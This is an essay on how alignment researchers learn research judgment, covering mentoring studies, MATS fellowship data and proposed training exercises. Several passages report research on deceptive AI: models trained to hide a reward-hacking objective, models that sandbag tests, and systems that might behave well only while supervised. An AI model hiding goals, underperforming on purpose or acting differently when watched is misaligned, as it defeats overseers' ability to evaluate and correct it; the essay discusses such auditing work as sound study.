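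When the trainee circulates a draft, a colleague notices within an afternoon that the argument depends on an unstated assumption, that the system can tell when people are supervising it. The trainee adds the assumption, and the conclusion now follows. This feedback is as definite as anything the experimenter learned in her first week. If the trainee can state part of the argument mathematically, he can also prove that part and have a computer check the proof.

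He can't learn from the colleague or the computer whether the assumption will be true of future systems. His mentor thinks it probably will. A researcher at the symposium doubts that training would produce a system that plans so far ahead, and someone else says the argument is correct but everyone already knew it. Some of them can point to experiments on current models. These give him better reasons to believe or doubt the assumption, but they don't settle what a much more capable system would do. If he revises the paper until all three are satisfied, he has become better at persuading them, but their approval can't show whether his judgment has improved too.

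Waiting for such a system may not settle the question either. The trainee would expect good behavior both from a trustworthy system and from one that behaves well only until people can no longer correct it. If the system behaves badly after that point, he will learn the answer too late for anyone to act on it.

### Scores and ratings

Fellowships also grade their trainees. In the winter of 2023–24, alumni graded the research plans at MATS, and people at the symposium rated the presentations. Reviewers still score the plans, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these scores with mentors' ratings of the same fellows. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, each with 72 to 98 fellows compared.

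The scores also had almost no relation to whether a fellow later published anything, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.08. The most recent fellows had had little time to publish. A reviewer who scores a plan for how much it would reduce risk from AI may also be looking for something different from a mentor who watches the daily work. Still, a fellow who gets a low score for her plan learns very little about how her mentor will rate her or whether the work will be published.

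MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* lists four qualities on which mentors rate fellows: domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". MATS (2026) analysed several cohorts and found that a single factor, in effect the mentor's overall opinion, accounted for 60–70% of the variation in ratings. Fellows who are good at one of these things may tend to be good at the others, or a mentor who likes a fellow's work may mark her up on everything (a halo effect). Either way, a fellow would learn little from the ratings about whether she is better at running experiments or at choosing them.

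The programme has the same difficulty judging itself. MATS staff wrote in 2023 that they could not easily evaluate a fellow's impact until 3 to 12 months after the programme. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes publication as a narrow outcome and the most distant one it can measure.

### What AI agents now do

The trainee with the steering vector would once have written most of her own code. In September 2025, Nanda told newcomers it was a mistake not to use language models as a core part of their coding. He had noticed a striking improvement between two groups of his MATS fellows about six months apart, and thought much of it came from better AI tools. In an interview with Wiblin, he said junior people could use language models to reach the frontier of a field much faster than they could have four years earlier.

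Coding agents, which write and run programs with little help, have improved greatly since then. A trainee in late 2026 can ask one to collect the conversations, compute the steering vector, run both controls and plot the results. Agents also do some of the investigation. By 2025 researchers had built simple ones that could examine a model and find a goal someone had hidden in it.

Agents speed up the parts of a project that already gave the quickest feedback. If a control experiment takes an afternoon instead of three days, the trainee can test more hypotheses in ten weeks and see more of them fail. She still has to decide which results to believe and check code she didn't write, and reviewers take as long as before.

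Mentors still look for technical skill. Applicants to the empirical track at MATS may have to take tests of both research taste and technical implementation. According to MATS, an older coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Coding skill may have mattered little once the fellowship began, but most of those admitted had probably done well on the test, which would leave too little difference between their scores to predict their ratings.

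Nanda lets applicants use language models for their 12-hour research problem because he wants to see how well they work with the tools they would really use. For exercises meant to teach coding, he tells beginners to use the model only as a tutor and not to copy its code. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a stricter rule for a test of judgment that about 394 applicants took for summer 2026. Possible results ranged from "Exceeds" to "Below expectations", with a separate label, "Cheated", for misusing AI tools.

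## Practices that can carry over to alignment research

It is hard to tell how much fellowships such as MATS teach, because they select people who might have done well anyway. People who study mentoring in other sciences have the same problem, but they have records of tens of thousands of careers and can compare students whose mentors seemed similar.

### What passes from mentor to student

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. To avoid crediting mentors with ability their students already had, Ma and colleagues grouped mentors who matched on 11 measures, including field, publications, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Students who graduated before the prize couldn't have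 chosen the mentor because of it, but they could have learned whatever made the prizewinning work possible.

These students were about five times as likely to win a prize themselves as students of the other mentors. The estimate fell to 2.1 times in an analysis that also controlled for the students' own citations, their coauthors and other differences. The two groups had looked alike when they started out, with jobs at universities of similar rank and no significant difference in IQ scores for a sample of them.

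For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for the others, but then they overtook them. In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Uzzi suggests that uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while scientists take longer to see the value of more controversial ideas.

Students did best when they worked on topics their mentor did not study and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues think the mentors had passed on tacit knowledge, such as how to select a problem, that the students could apply to new topics.

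Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, found nearly the opposite among 11,289 American biomedical scientists in their first ten years of running a laboratory. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's won more major grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and published more papers. Ding and colleagues also credit tacit knowledge, which they think passes more easily between people who work on similar things, whereas the other team used it to explain why students gain by leaving their mentor's topics. Neither team measured tacit knowledge directly.

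The findings may still be compatible. Ding and colleagues looked at early careers, when the students of future prizewinners also lagged for some years, and at grants, which are awarded for a convincing plan. In an earlier version of their paper, they found only weak evidence that overlap helped scientific impact. *Exaptation* (2024) reports that students had the most long-term impact if they moved a moderate distance from their mentor's topics, and less if they stayed very close or moved very far away. A trainee might therefore do well to begin on her mentor's topic and leave it later, though none of these studies tested this by assigning trainees to do it.

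None of them shows that the students' judgment improved, either. Prizes, grants and citations depend on what other scientists think, and a surgeon who performed radical mastectomies could have done well by such measures for decades. Students of a future prizewinner may also have succeeded because their mentor introduced them to influential people. Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026), in *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, asked holders of NIH career grants about their mentors. Research mentors were associated with publications and grants, while career benefits and personal support came more often from other kinds of mentor, such as coaches and sponsors.

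Many scientists also learn from more than one mentor. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, examined 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedicine, who had one mentor in graduate school and another as postdocs. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more to their success, and those who combined ideas from both mentors did better. Like the surgical residents who learned two ways to stitch a chest tube, these researchers could compare their teachers' habits.

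### Working beside a team that has made a method succeed

A physicist in 1971 had to visit a working laser because the papers left out important details. Machine-learning researchers can publish the code that produced a result, so a trainee might expect to manage without a visit.

Code helps a great deal, but it can still need explaining. *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, a public log he began in November 2023 while working on several alignment projects, describes his attempt to test a new method on an existing benchmark. His collaborator was on holiday, and Kwa couldn't make sense of the benchmark code in a reasonable time. Two days later he got one test running after a few hours' work, so help would have saved him days at most.

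Other methods are harder to check. In *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), an interview about his work at Anthropic and elsewhere, Perez said he wanted a reliable public implementation of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The interviewer asked how anyone could tell that an implementation was correct without a working one to compare it with. Perez said this was hard, and that it helped to have someone who had done it before.

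A trainee could learn a method in four steps:

1. She tries to reproduce it from the paper and code, and writes down where she got stuck.
2. She joins the team for a few weeks and helps with a project it is already running.
3. She applies the method on her own to a model the team has not tried.
4. She publishes the result along with the number of attempts it took, including the failures.

Trying to replicate a published result trains an apprentice to tell a fault in her own set-up from a false claim in the paper, and to decide how many failed attempts to make before stopping.

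University teachers of machine learning have already tried the first step. *ReproducedPapers.org* (Yildiz et al., 2020) describes a website where students post their attempts to reproduce published papers. They can write all the code themselves or just rerun existing code with different settings. Students reported that about 40% of the attempts succeeded and about 40% failed. Yildiz and colleagues think the work makes students more critical. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah recommends something like the second step. He says that helping with someone else's project gives newcomers practical knowledge of an area before they commit to their own direction. The full sequence, with a count of failed attempts, is only a proposal.

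Some evidence suggests that contact with the original researchers helps others reproduce their results. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to reproduce 255 papers with independently written code, and counted a paper as reproducible if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, notes that reproductions in the field have gone better when the original authors helped, which was not the case for the psychology experiments in Many Labs 4. But authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help.

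A trainee who joins a team may pick up its confidence along with its technique. If the method then fails on her model, the team can say she used it badly, and she may believe them. She and the team can reduce this risk by agreeing before the third step on what result would count against the method, as the psychologists who tested the claim about hand movements did. They would also have to agree that her model is a fair test, which may be difficult if nobody knows why the method works.

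### Handing over the design of an experiment

The junior researcher described earlier trained a model to give shorter answers and found, in two out of three runs, that it agreed more often with false statements. Correcting someone may take more words than agreeing, so training for short answers may have removed the corrections. It is also possible that any further training would have made this model more agreeable, or that the two runs were a coincidence. Designing an experiment to distinguish these explanations is a task that a mentor can hand over in stages, as an attending surgeon does with a gallbladder operation.

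| Level | What the mentor does | What the trainee does | When she moves up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watching | Designs the experiment aloud and gives a reason for each comparison | Writes down her own choice before hearing the mentor's | She can say which explanation each comparison tests |
| 2. Active help | Lists the possible explanations and corrects her plan before anything runs | Proposes a comparison for each explanation | Her plans need only small changes |
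| 3. Passive help | Asks questions, and steps in only if the result would be impossible to interpret | Lists the explanations herself and says what result would count against each | She finds most flaws before the mentor does |
| 4. Supervision only | Reads the plan and the result afterwards, unless she asks for help sooner | Designs and runs the experiment alone | She can do the same for an unfamiliar problem |

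At the second level, the trainee might suggest repeating the original training ten times and training another model to give longer answers. Her mentor would point out that she also needs a model trained on answers of ordinary length, to see whether training alone has the effect. At the third level, she would include that model without being told to. At the fourth, she might notice a possibility neither of them had listed. If her scoring program counts every answer without a correction as agreement, a model that says less will appear to agree more. She would read a sample of the answers before training any more models.

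The proposed scale, adapted from the one surgeons use, trains skill in designing experiments. Its support comes from surgery, where attendings give higher ratings as residents gain experience, but that doesn't show that using a scale makes anyone learn faster. Alignment mentors already give trainees different amounts of freedom. Perez likes to follow whatever looks promising in quick experiments, but thinks this works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor can set or check the direction.

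After each experiment, the mentor would record how much help he gave and how much he expected to give next time. Rating one experiment at a time should make the score depend less on how much he likes the trainee in general. The trainee would also need a separate rating for each task. *How I Think About My Research Process* divides a research project into stages, and someone who can design a good test alone may still need a lot of help finding an idea worth testing.

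An attending can usually see that a resident is about to cut the wrong duct, but a research mentor may reject a good plan because he hasn't thought of the explanation it would test. A trainee who learns to please him will move up the scale anyway. A poor experiment usually wastes only a few days and harms nobody, so when the mentor and trainee disagree, they can each write down what they expect, run both versions and compare the results. With coding agents, this may take an afternoon. The scale would be much harder to defend for choosing research questions, because the mentor and trainee seldom have time to pursue both choices.

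### Predicting the next step in an annotated project

Kwa's journal suits the chess exercise in which the learner covers up the next move. In the entry for 13 November 2023, he describes a project on KataGo, a strong Go program. He and Adrià Garriga-Alonso wanted to understand how the program plans ahead, so they tried to make it choose the worst move instead of the best. Early results looked promising, because altering a remarkably small part of the network made it play almost the worst possible move, according to KataGo's own evaluation of the position.

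The learner stops there and writes down what she would do next. Suppose she decides to examine the altered part of the network, because such a small part might show where the planning happens. She then reads that Kwa suspected the network was doing something trivial, so he adapted existing software to display its moves. He saw that the network always played in the top left or bottom left corner. He had done about 14 days of work by then and wished he had looked sooner.

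Her notes show that she took a good score as evidence of planning without asking what simple behaviour could earn the same score. She can look for that mistake in her own work. She can also stop again and decide whether to continue the project. Kwa planned to repeat the training with moves near the edge of the board forbidden, but first put the project aside to work on something else. The entries end three weeks later with no result from the new run, so the learner can compare her decision with his but can't find out which was better.

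An entry from 5 December makes a useful second exercise. Kwa was testing a method for finding circuits, the connections in a network that carry out a particular task. He ran it on a small model that researchers had built to reverse a sequence using a known circuit of 11 connections. His method found a circuit with only two, which worked almost perfectly. A learner who remembers the Go program may suspect a mistake, as Kwa did. He spent much of a week confused by such results and wrote more and more tests, but the two connections were correct. One component gave the same output for every valid input, so swapping in its output from another input changed nothing. Kwa was right to be suspicious both times, and the learner must work out which check would have settled each case fastest.

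Kwa wrote these entries before he knew how the projects would end. Researchers who describe their decisions later tend to choose the ones that worked, as Botvinnik did with his games. Perez recalls paying people to write questions to test whether models seek power. Each batch took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the questions over the weekend, and by the end of it he had hundreds of working tests. A learner today would probably guess that decision, because using models for such work is now normal.

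These records are public, but using them for a covered-move exercise is a proposal. The closest evidence comes from four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, with no comparison group. Trainees who write arguments would need different records. The *Research Taste* page on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post, links to an interview about how one researcher does conceptual work.

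A more serious problem is that the researcher in the record may have poor judgment. One commenter on Perez's interview wrote that his way of choosing projects would reliably produce publications but make almost no difference, because someone else would have done similar work anyway. Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects. He thought he and the commenter might disagree about whether alignment research is short of ideas or of people to carry them out.

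A chess player could settle such an argument with an engine. A teacher who uses the interview can print the criticism beside Perez's account, so the learner can compare her reasons with those of two researchers who disagree. For a technical decision, such as whether to look at the Go program's moves, the journal itself often contains the answer.

### Reviewing failed projects

Researchers finish few projects, so they need to learn as much as they can from each. *A model of research skill*, a post that draws on interviews with successful researchers, describes feedback in research as worse than in programming or start-ups. A review of a finished project can help if it separates bad decisions from bad luck. Surgeons find this difficult when they already know that the patient died.

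1. Before starting, the researcher writes down why she chose the project, what else she could have done, how likely she thinks it is to succeed and what would make her stop.
2. When it ends, a colleague who doesn't know the outcome reads these notes and says whether he would have made the same choices.
3. The group hears what happened and asks whether she skipped a cheap check that would have exposed the problem.
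4. The group reviews some successful projects in the same way, because a careless decision can turn out well.

Reviews like this would train researchers to decide which risks are worth taking and when to stop. Disappointments from the same month of Kwa's journal show how a review might separate mistakes from bad luck. Waiting two weeks to look at the Go program's moves was a mistake, as Kwa says himself, because checking them took little effort. He and a colleague also found a counterexample to someone's idea for extending their mathematical results. That looks like bad luck, since the idea was reasonable and failed for a reason they hadn't yet seen.

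The third case is less clear. Kwa hoped that better ways of finding circuits would help researchers remove dangerous abilities from models, then found a paper that already did more than half of what he wanted. Whether he should have found it earlier depends on how carefully he had searched, which the journal doesn't record. Notes from the start of the project could have shown this.

Alignment trainees have already published reviews of their own projects. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe three weeks at MATS under the researcher John Wentworth. They first chose to look for a general way to turn intuitive ideas, such as roundness, into exact mathematical definitions. They hoped to apply it later to concepts that matter in alignment, such as agency. After some reading and a conversation with another researcher, they decided the project was bad and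 went back to choosing a project. They had run no experiment that could have gone wrong by chance, so a reviewer would ask whether they could have had the conversation before they chose the project.

Perez describes a harder case, in which a project makes some progress but never produces a clear result. A researcher who asks only whether the work is useful can always answer yes, so Perez advises comparing it with a particular alternative. He also considers it a warning sign if each experiment takes more than a day or the first one needs a month of preparation. Before starting a project, he sends colleagues a two-page plan. He says the most relevant comment is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded.

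Asking someone who doesn't know the outcome to read the plan is a proposal, and there is little evidence in either surgery or alignment that reviews improve judgment. Reviewers also rarely know what would have happened if the researcher had continued. The Glasgow physicists failed for about a year to measure a high Q in sapphire, and reviewers might have told them to stop halfway through. Researchers who are repeatedly told they should have given up sooner may start to avoid difficult projects.

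Written predictions can help here, because luck tends to even out over many of them. Suppose a researcher gives each of 20 separate experiments a 70% chance of working. If one fails, she learns almost nothing about her judgment. But about 14 should work, and if only eight do, she was very probably overconfident, since bad luck alone would produce eight or fewer successes only about once in 200 times. She could collect 20 predictions about single experiments in a few months, while 20 about whole projects would take many years. However, being right about single experiments doesn't prove that she can choose a project.

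### Studying alone between meetings

Strong chess players do much of their studying alone, and a research fellow also spends most of her week without her mentor. She can use some of that time to prepare questions that only he can answer.

Like Nanda, Olah treats a mentor's opinion as a quick, though less reliable, substitute for testing an idea. He suggests writing a list of ideas and asking a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10. Over a week, a trainee might use the method like this:

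1. She writes down ten ideas, rates them herself and sends the mentor the list without her ratings.
2. While she waits, she reads the opening of a new paper, predicts which experiments it will report and what they will find, and then checks.
3. She compares the mentor's ratings with her own and tries to work out the reasons for the largest differences.
4. They spend the meeting on the differences she couldn't explain.

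She can also keep her old lists of ideas. When somebody else publishes work on one of those ideas, she can compare the result with what she expected, as Olah recommends. This gives her feedback from actual results as well as from her mentor.

This routine trains researchers to judge ideas before spending months on them. Researchers already use parts of it, but the weekly schedule is a proposal. Olah believes some of his exercises helped him and occasionally people he mentored, but he calls the article a rough note and has no comparison group.

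Some researchers would object to the mentor's role. Olah quotes Christian Szegedy, who said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that his best work began with ideas everybody dismissed. Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students not to listen to established researchers at all. Olah thinks there is a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warns about survivorship bias, since people hear much less from those who ignored their mentors and failed. He also expects many doctoral students would struggle to set their own direction from the beginning. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the students who succeeded on their own topics had first trained with a mentor.

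A trainee who studies alone may also have nothing reliable to check her answers against. Published papers contain mistakes, and she could learn to predict those too. For technical skills, she can practise on models like the one in Kwa's December entry, whose workings researchers know because they built them in. Kwa thought these models gave the best feedback of the problems he was considering, but he worried that a method that did better on them might do worse on ordinary trained models. Even the answer key can mislead, because it listed 11 connections when two were enough, and a trainee who found only those two might have marked herself wrong.

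## Conditions that alignment research lacks, and partial substitutes

Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* says that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under certain conditions. Alignment research meets some of the six conditions for learning judgment from a teacher, but mostly for small technical questions. For example, a trainee who finds two connections where the answer key lists 11 can still show by experiment that two are enough, but she can't do the same for a claim about how a much more capable system will behave.

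| Condition | Laser building | Surgery | Chess | Empirical alignment | Conceptual alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed test of success | The laser works | A safe operation, though not whether the patient needed it | The result of the game | For the experiment, not for the safety of a more capable system | For whether the argument follows, not for its assumptions |
| Quick feedback | Yes, once the parts are in place | Minutes to years | Hours, or seconds with an engine | Hours for code, months or never for the choice of question | Days from colleagues, perhaps never from events |
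| Teacher with proven mastery | Has a working laser | Certificate and patients' records | Rating | Technical record, otherwise peers' opinion | Mostly peers' opinion |
| Teacher can prevent harm | Seldom necessary | Yes | Not necessary | Can stop a wasted month, but not a mistake the whole field shares | Only if the mentor sees the flaw |
| Long shared work | Often just visits | Years, with several attendings | Optional | Ten or twelve weeks, often extended | Ten or twelve weeks, often extended |
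| Stable task | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Models change within months | Questions last, but the systems they concern don't exist yet |

Shared work is the easiest missing condition to supply, because a programme can last longer. It is harder to make up for the lack of a reliable test of success, the teacher's limited record and the changing task.

### What a working experiment leaves open

The fellow who subtracted a steering vector from a model and found that it agreed with fewer false statements has a working method in much the same sense that a physicist has a working laser. Anyone can repeat the measurement. But she wants to know whether the method would keep a far more capable system honest, and her experiment doesn't test the two assumptions she would need to make. One is that such a system would produce its agreement in a similar way, and the other is that it wouldn't behave differently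 because people were testing it.

Trying the method on the more capable system might not show whether the method works. A good method makes the system safe, but if researchers can judge the system's safety only by methods of this kind, they are in the experimenters' regress, because they can't check the method without already trusting others like it. Surgeons who performed radical mastectomies similarly took fewer tumours in the scar as evidence of longer survival, which they couldn't observe at the time, but they could at least count deaths eventually.

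Alignment researchers often disagree about which studies would help. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Given two proposals, two researchers preferred the same one 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Afterwards, agreement with people outside the pair reached 68% where a researcher felt strongly confident, and stayed near chance elsewhere.

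Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreement to one person misreading the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. An agreed test would eventually resolve those differences, but not the 21% of disagreement that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and as little as six months' experience in the field. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought this was too little basis for a considered opinion. People who spent a day on each proposal might agree more often, though they still wouldn't know how future systems behave.

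### A mentor's reputation

A chess coach's rating is based on games whose results nobody disputes, and it falls when the coach loses. Alignment mentors have no such rating, only papers, jobs at respected organisations and the good opinion of colleagues. For the winter 2024–25 programme at MATS, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to accept 80 fellows. MATS says it wants to choose mentors using expert opinions about research directions, gathered from a range of perspectives in the field.

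This is a sensible policy when there are no ratings to consult. Averaging many opinions removes some of the noise that Baig and colleagues found, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the experts share. Peer opinion is better evidence of technical skill than of research judgment, because colleagues can run a mentor's code and repeat his experiments but have no comparable way to check his sense of which methods will matter in five years. He may also keep a reputation earned with one good idea long after his judgment has stopped being useful.

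The same gap limits how far a mentor can protect anyone from a trainee's mistakes. If he sees the flaw in her plan, he can stop her from wasting a month. But the worst outcome would be a developer relying on a safety method that doesn't work, and a mentor who also believed in the method would have no reason to intervene.

### Experience that dates

An attending who learned the anatomy of the bile duct in 1995 can still teach it, but alignment mentors study systems that companies replace every few months. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose machine-learning experiments. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every three months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0), roughly the length of a twelve-week fellowship. A mentor who decided in spring that models couldn't plan a series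 of experiments may be giving bad advice by autumn.

How fast models are improving depends on the measure. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Some lessons also hardly go out of date. A trainee will need a control group whichever model she studies, and a gap in an argument from 2015 is still there today. She should most often check her mentor's intuitions about what a model will probably do, or which technique will probably work on it.

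### Models with planted flaws

A chess learner can cover up a move and test herself because the answer is already recorded. Alignment researchers can create known answers by training a flaw into a model and asking other people to find it, an exercise called an auditing game.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective of reward hacking, or getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

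Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder problem. One team trained five models, two of which scored below their ability on some tests. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to estimate how likely it was that each model was hiding its ability, and a referee judged their evidence.

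The investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and missed one of the two underperforming ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Similar methods had mostly worked in an earlier practice game with simpler models, so a trainee who had played only that game could easily have thought she was good at telling underperforming models from harmless ones.

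A fellowship could use such games for training as follows:

1. Someone outside the group trains several models, leaves some of them without a flaw, and keeps the list.
2. The trainee investigates for a week and writes down how likely she thinks each flaw is, with her evidence.
3. Her mentor does the same without seeing the list or her notes.
4. They open the list together and look for the point where each of them went wrong.

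Nobody seems to have tested whether this proposal improves judgment. The third step is included to test the mentor. After a dozen games, a trainee would have some evidence, independent of his reputation, of her mentor's skill as an investigator.

She could also practise alone. Sheshadri and colleagues have released 56 models with 14 planted behaviours between them. One of these behaviours, deferring to users even when they are wrong, resembles the junior researcher's odd result. She could use each model as a test only once, because she would remember the answer. The team avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the investigator, with ten guesses per attempt. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool.

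The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the flaw into the model. Across all the tools, it averaged 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Some tools that helped with the easier models made it do worse on the harder ones. Trainees would need practice on several kinds of model, or they would learn which tools work for one method of planting flaws and assume the same tools work for the others.

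Evidence was also easier to find than to interpret. One model became steadily more excited over a conversation. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the behaviour for flattery and gave the wrong answer. Trainees probably make similar mistakes, and a game with a known answer would reveal them.

Planting a flaw leaves out some of the real task's difficulty. Sheshadri and colleagues say that this kind of narrow training may leave traces that make the flaw easier to find than one that emerged gradually. The original model may also have faults that nobody planted, so an investigator can find a real problem and still lose the game. Taylor and colleagues say that a model that decided to hide its abilities through its own reasoning might be easier to catch than theirs, or harder if it adapted to the investigation.

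People can also only plant flaws they have thought of. Someone who does well at these games has learned to investigate a model and state her confidence honestly, but she may be no better at guessing which flaws will appear in the next generation of systems.

### Scoring the choice of experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark comes closer to testing how well a researcher chooses the next move. They wrote eight machine-learning problems and recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The person or AI model being tested chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does all the programming. Each gets the same agent and 40 hours on one specialised chip.

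The eight problems are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn describe a similar one. The researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from about five billion taken from raw web pages, to train a small language model on nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, yet each language counts equally in the score. A researcher might start with equal shares, which means repeating the Zulu text several times, and then test whether filtering out cookie notices helps more than changing the shares.

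The score measures how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given level of performance. Someone who gets there in 10 hours is twice as efficient as the best expert if that expert took 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

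The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment. The experts' habit would have helped the junior researcher who saw an effect in two training runs out of three, and it is simple enough to teach in an afternoon.

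A trainee who worked on such problems would get quick feedback, independent of her mentor, on a skill that mentors otherwise judge by opinion. Since Jaffe and Sherburn haven't released their problems, a fellowship would have to write its own, which would take about 30 hours each if it worked at their pace. It would also have to find out whether practice helps, because the experts attempted the problems to set a standard, not to learn.

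The scores cover only part of what an alignment researcher decides. The researcher gets a ready-made problem and a reliable measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that measure on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Alignment researchers often have no such measure. They are also usually trying to find out whether a claim is true, and someone who can raise a score may still be bad at noticing that it measures the wrong thing.

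It would be harder still to select people this way. A model's results on TasteVal often differed enormously from one problem to another, so a single attempt would reveal little about an applicant. MATS gave its summer 2026 applicants a much shorter test of research judgment. In a random pair of applicants, one ranked by at least one mentor and the other by none, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Mentors ranked 47% of those in the top category and 12% of those in the bottom one.

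But these rankings were opinions formed before anyone had done any research, and MATS implies that the mentors already knew the test results. The rest of the application isn't a reliable guide either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that it accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts, each with between 55 and 67 fellows in the comparison. A test like TasteVal might be a better guide, but nobody has compared people's scores with their later research.

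### Forecasting one's own results

A researcher can score her own forecasts using her ordinary experiments, so she doesn't need special problems. A study of AI agents shows that she would have to record more than the odds she gave.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six AI models seven recent papers and asked for small follow-up experiments. Each model set a passing threshold for each experiment it proposed, estimated the chance that the result would pass, and ranked its proposals by how much they were worth pursuing. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked. A researcher who runs only her favourites never finds out which experiments she was wrong to reject, so she would do well to run an occasional low-ranked one, at least when it requires few resources.

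Whether a proposal passed depended heavily on its threshold. Four of the proposals for one paper tested the same idea, and all the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three had a threshold of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of eight and failed. A trainee can therefore improve her success rate by setting a lower threshold, and a mentor who compares trainees by how often their experiments "work" will reward those who do.

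The models' forecasts were better than assuming the average success rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the short descriptions of the experiments. A trainee could make the same comparison by asking a colleague to forecast her results from her one-paragraph plan. If his forecasts are as good as the ones she makes after a month on the project, she hasn't learned much in that month about what to expect.

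The models forecast well, but that didn't make them good at choosing experiments. The experiment a model ranked first was no more likely to be the most valuable of its five than the one it had written down first. This is weak evidence because AI models also judged the experiments' value. But people could also easily be good at forecasting without being good at choosing, since anyone can forecast accurately by running experiments with obvious results.

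Jaffe and Sherburn found a hint that forecasting helps with choosing experiments. When they made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping. The model became 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement. The model also read much more of the literature, which may explain any gain.

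Forecasts help conceptual researchers less. The trainee who argued that good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence could forecast what experiments on next year's models will show about his main assumption, but he would have to wait much longer to score a forecast about the systems that concern him most.

### Other sciences with slow feedback

Mathematicians and cosmologists may find these conditions too demanding. In *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*, a mathematician describes taste as a learned and partly tacit prediction of which problems and definitions will prove fruitful, and says that one can fully confirm it only by pursuing those problems and definitions. That can take decades. Cosmologists can't repeat the history of the universe, because they have only one to study.

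Physicists who looked for gravitational waves had even less evidence to learn from. They trained students throughout the 46 years between Weber's first reports and the first real detection, and those students' students built detectors that worked. If teachers can pass on good judgment without a single real detection, alignment researchers don't need to wait for an agreed test of safety before they train anyone.

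People in each of these fields could catch certain mistakes long before they knew whether their larger choices were right. A mathematician's proof can be checked even if the problem turns out to be unimportant. Students can also practise on old mathematics whose importance is already clear. The essay recommends trying to define the objects in a book oneself before comparing the result with the author's definitions. Alignment trainees can also check the mathematical parts of an argument, but they have few old questions of settled importance to practise on.

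The gravitational-wave physicists knew from theory how large a signal to expect. They could also calibrate each detector and measure how much more sensitive it was than the last. In 2010 a few of them secretly added a false signal to the data, and their colleagues analysed it for months before learning that it wasn't real. This was an auditing game with a great advantage over the ones in alignment, because the physicists knew from theory what a real signal would look like.

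Cosmologists can't repeat the Big Bang, but they can observe the same sky using instruments with different faults. In 2014 a team with a telescope at the South Pole announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe. Within a year, satellite measurements showed that dust in our galaxy could account for the signal.

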